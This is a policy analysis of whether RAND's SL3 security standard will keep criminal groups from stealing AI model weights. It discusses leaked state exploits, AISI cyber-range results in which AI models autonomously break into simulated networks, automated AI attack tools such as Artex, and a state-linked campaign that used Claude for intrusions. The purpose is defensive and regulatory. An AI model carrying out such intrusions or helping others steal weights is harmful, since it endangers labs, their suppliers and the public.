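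Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs of whether software is getting harder to exploit. If brokers start paying much more for unreported flaws, the flaws are probably getting scarcer, though a rush of new buyers would also raise prices. If investigators catch spies bribing employees and tampering with deliveries more often, software may have become harder to exploit. Labs could also publish how long they take to install critical security patches, which would show whether fixes from Mozilla and others reach the systems that hold the weights.

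If a profit-seeking criminal group hid in a supplier's software for months and then used it to get past several layers of defence, SL3 would have to stop slow supply chain attacks too, which would further hinder spy services. None of the attacks in the spring of 2026 came close to this.

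## How state tools and AI raise what criminals can do

SL3 keeps criminals out only as long as they remain about as capable as they are now. They can become more capable by getting tools that a state built, or by using AI for work that used to require a state's experts.

### Tools that escape from their makers

For years the NSA had an exploit called EternalBlue, code that used a flaw in Windows to take over computers. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established how it got them. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later, and on 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel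 appointments.

The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, which people often cite as a case of criminals getting a state's weapon. The attack is therefore better evidence that one state's tool can reach another state. Ordinary criminals probably also had EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used, because the security company Proofpoint found that a hidden cryptocurrency miner had been spreading through it before WannaCry appeared.

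A lab at SL3 would have been fairly safe from WannaCry, because RAND's seven-day rule for critical updates would have required it to install the patch more than seven weeks before the attack. It would have been in more danger in the months before the patch was released, when outsiders probably already had a working exploit and customers could not yet fix the flaw.

That period may have lasted years in the case of Peter Williams, the contractor's manager who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, with further payments for technical support. His employer lost $35 million. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026) identifies the employer as Trenchant, part of the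 defence company L3Harris, and the broker as Operation Zero. The Treasury says Operation Zero resold the tools to at least one unauthorised user. The broker's customers include the Russian government.

The eight components cost $4 million, or about $500,000 each, which is within the $1 million that RAND assumes a criminal syndicate can spend on one operation. A component is not a complete attack, and a broker will charge more than it paid, but a gang could still buy work that it could not do itself.

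Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes how a kit of 23 iPhone exploits, which form five complete attacks, reached criminals. In February 2025, Google caught a surveillance company's customer using parts of the kit. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, a profit-seeking group in China had put the full kit on fake financial websites, where it searched visitors' phones for cryptocurrency wallets.

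The kit probably came from an American contractor. Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, quotes two former L3Harris employees who told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built 'Coruna' iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that it remains unclear how the kit leaked, so we can't conclude that Williams sold it.

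Coruna works only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, so phones with current software were already safe from it when the Chinese group got the kit. Patches make a leaked exploit useless within months or years, but the people who studied it keep what they learned. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups now have advanced techniques that they can combine with newly found flaws.

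### Who counts as non-state

The Coruna kit apparently passed from a contractor to a company's customer, then to spies and then to thieves. A standard that covers only "non-state" attackers assumes that a lab can tell them from state attackers.

Some people who hack for governments work for private companies. In 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company. They said it had hacked for China's security ministries for $10,000 to $75,000 per email inbox, and had also broken into targets on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it found. A company that hacks without a client is a criminal looking for a buyer, and it becomes a state's agent once a ministry pays.

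Other governments tolerate criminal gangs and sometimes use them. In 2019 the US Treasury said that the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian gang that stole from banks, had also worked for Russia's security service, the FSB. Even if nobody in government ordered a particular theft, a state protects a gang like this from arrest, which RAND lists among the advantages of OC4 attackers.

North Korea's government hackers are after money, as criminals are, but they steal it for the state and have a government's patience. The FBI blamed them for taking about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That is more than the $1 billion budget RAND assumes for a top-priority operation.

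Qi Haotian, in the Brookings essays, concludes from such overlaps that commitments between governments aren't enough and companies and research institutions have to take part. The overlaps also cause a more basic problem for a protection standard, because they make "non-state" hard to define. A definition based on who employs the attacker leaves out North Koreans who rob banks for their government, though most people would want the standard to stop them. Defining it by motive would cover them, but a lab would then have to withstand a fairly capable state.

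The American and Chinese governments would therefore do better to copy American nuclear regulators and define the lower tier by what attackers can do, whoever employs them. But the standard would then depend on an estimate of gangs' abilities, which AI is changing quickly.

### Twice the task length every few months

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the most detailed measurements of AI hacking ability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gave models self-contained hacking tasks and estimated how long each would take a human expert, timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and using expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeded 80 per cent of the time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length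 was 16 minutes of expert time.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Two models released soon afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year (2^(12/4.7)). At that rate, 16 minutes becomes about an hour and a half after one year and about nine hours after two. If it doubles every eight months, as the older estimate has it, the yearly factor is only 2.8.

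These estimates have wide margins of error. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the best models properly. The trend is fairly robust, however. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from the research organisation METR's software tasks.

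AISI's tasks are separate exercises in which nobody is watching for intruders, so a model that can do tasks 5.9 times as long is not 5.9 times as likely to succeed in stealing from a lab. A real attack consists of many steps, and a mistake at any of them can alert the defenders. A model that succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time would complete a ten-step attack without a mistake only about 11 per cent of the time. If it succeeded at each step 95 per cent of the time, it would complete the attack without a mistake about 60 per cent of the time. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore matter more than a large increase in task length.

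A model that writes excellent exploits does not give a gang a loyal agent inside the lab or the power to intercept a delivery of servers.

### A hardened network falls

AISI also tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

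AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, without planting a route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for office work, management and research. The model started without a login and had to obtain the password data of the research section's main administrator account.

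AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. The table below adds times and costs from Help Net Security.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

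AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. At the median cost per run, an amateur with RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could pay for five runs, and a syndicate with $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000.

Yet the range was easier to attack than a well-run lab in several ways. Its machines had automatic protection, but there were no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency,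 warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The missing security staff matter most for SL3. A gang that makes thousands of attempts needs only one to succeed, but a lab with decoys and continuous monitoring should detect the attempts long before there are that many. SL3 also keeps the weights behind a restricted interface and an approval rule, so an intruder with an administrator's password would still have to get past those controls.

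The result may also understate the danger. AISI regards it as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), and better software around the model or a skilled human partner could improve it. Earlier in 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski concluded in *Sovereign by necessity?* that AI in known campaigns exploited familiar weaknesses and did not yet give attackers access where basic security was sound. The Zero Energy result weakens that reassurance, although it came from a simulation rather than a real campaign. In July 2026, AI agents also broke into a real company during a test.

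### When criminals get the same models

Criminals can't rent the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that AISI tested. They have to get round the public version's safeguards, steal the weights or wait for an open model to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long that wait would be.

AISI gave models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran them on the cyber ranges. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well on the tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the ranges it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation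 (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, open models that lag the best closed models by four to seven months can handle tasks between about a third and just over half as long. With the same lag behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, an open model would be able to solve Zero Energy between January and April 2027.

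That date is very uncertain. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring of 2026. Kimi K3, an open model announced that July, had mixed early results. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only about three months after AISI reported the first success by a closed model. But it never gained full control on 41 tasks that required exploiting recent browser flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. Chinese companies have also begun to withhold weights or reduce their models' hacking abilities, which may lengthen the lag.

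Criminals are already using the models they can get. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports on Artex, which the FBI describes as a free program that connects to almost any language model and runs much of an attack automatically. Some intruders who used it went from choosing a target to having privileged access in under three hours. Its Chinese developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. Attackers mostly run it with cheap DeepSeek models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

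Both spies and criminals use Artex. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists a South Korean gang that attacked more than 90 organisations, mostly with Artex, and a Chinese espionage group that tried to breach more than 200 and got into at least nine. On those figures, the spies may have breached less than 5 per cent of their targets. The program is best at finding neglected systems, such as old supplier portals, and its activity is conspicuous enough to set off alarms, so it threatens a lab's suppliers more than a well-guarded server holding model weights.

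A gang that stole the weights of a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could immediately use the model to attack another lab, so the first theft could make later ones easier.

### A gap that moves without closing

AI also helps defenders, as Mozilla's fixes to Firefox showed, but only if they install the fixes quickly. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, whereas RAND's SL3 list allows a week for some systems.

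The strongest states are also becoming more capable. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check Claude's results because they were sometimes false. A leading intelligence service can combine such a model with software flaws it has kept secret, human agents and far more computing power than a gang could afford.

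A simple calculation shows how states can stay well ahead of criminals even after SL3 stops keeping criminals out. Suppose a gang has ten people for six months, or 5 person-years, and a spy service has 100 people for a year, or 100 person-years. Suppose also that stealing the weights from an SL3 lab takes 20 person-years. That 20 is invented, as are the effects of AI below.

| Situation | Work needed | Gang | Spy service | Who gets in |
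|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 5 | 100 | Spy service |
| AI makes both five times as productive | 20 | 25 | 500 | Both |
| The same, but defenders triple the work needed | 60 | 25 | 500 | Spy service |
| AI helps the gang tenfold and the service twofold; defenders triple the work needed | 60 | 50 | 200 | Spy service, with the gang close behind |

In the second row, the service still has 20 times the gang's capacity, but the lab no longer keeps the gang out. In the third, better defence again stops the gang but not the service. In the last row, the service has only four times the gang's capacity, which leaves much less room for a defence that stops the gang but not the service.

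The last row is plausible because a gang with few experts gains more from AI that can do expert work than an intelligence service that already employs hundreds of experts. But all work is interchangeable in the calculation, and AI adds little to a gang's ability to recruit, enter buildings or tamper with hardware, so part of the gap should last longer than calculated.

### The keys that stayed weak

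Governments have tried before to set protection at a level that only a spy service could overcome. In the 1990s, American rules limited the encryption that companies could export, often to 512-bit keys for RSA, a method that browsers and websites use to set up secure connections. Breaking such a key then took an organisation with a great deal of computing power. The United States relaxed the rules around 2000, but many programs kept the weak option so that they would still work with older ones.

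In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked modern browsers and servers into using the old export-grade keys. By then anyone could break a 512-bit RSA key in hours for about $100 in rented computing. Logjam exploited a different method of agreeing on keys, and after about a week of preparation, researchers could use it to break individual connections in minutes.

Export rules forced companies to sell weak products, while tiered cooperation would let labs exceed SL3. But the precedent shows that a limit can stay in place after the facts that justified it have changed. The keys stayed at 512 bits even as computers became faster and factoring methods improved, and many websites still accepted them some 15 years after the government stopped requiring them.

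### A fixed standard and a moving one

Two governments could adopt RAND's SL3 list as it stood in 2024, or they could require labs to withstand whatever criminals can currently do.

| | Fixed at SL3 | Tied to criminals' current abilities |
|---|---|---|
| What a lab must do | Adopt a known list of measures | Withstand the best attacks that a gang could mount this year |
| How inspectors check | Compare the lab with the list | Attack it, or a realistic copy, and repeat the test regularly |
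| Main weakness | Criminals may overtake it | Requirements may change faster than labs can build |
| Effect on spy services | Access gets easier as their tools improve | Each revision may close some of their routes |

A fixed list suits labs because they can plan for it, and spy services because they can be fairly sure of still getting in. But the list may soon be insufficient. According to Engadget, the NCSC already advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

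The moving standard protects better against criminals if someone revises it often enough. American nuclear regulators took about a year and a half to issue new orders after September 2001. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, AI can complete tasks about 14 times as long after a year and a half, and about 1.6 times as long after three months. Yearly revision would probably be too slow for software, though task length is only a rough guide to how much the requirements should change.

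Labs can't rebuild their data centres every three months. Open models lag behind closed ones, so testing today's closed models gives labs some warning of what criminals may be able to download in four to seven months. That is enough time to replace software, change monitoring and restrict access, but not to develop new chips or put up an isolated building. For measures that take two years, the standard would have to anticipate what criminals will be able to do two years from now, which in practice means starting on parts of SL4 early.

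In the United States, CAISI could run the tests needed for the revisions, with CISA and the FBI supplying evidence of what gangs are doing. CAISI and Britain's AISI showed that such work can be quick when they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model was announced. China would need a body that its labs trusted to do the same. The United States and China could use the best open models as a common yardstick, because each can download the same model and run it against a mock lab at home without showing the other its real defences.

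Such tests would miss bribery, leaked exploits and any other threat that doesn't come from a model. Intelligence agencies know more about these threats, and an agency that has lost a tool may be the only one that knows the standard needs to change. But it also has a reason to keep quiet, because if it warned the labs, they would defend against a method it may still be using. The agencies should therefore supply evidence, and a civilian body should decide when criminals have caught up.
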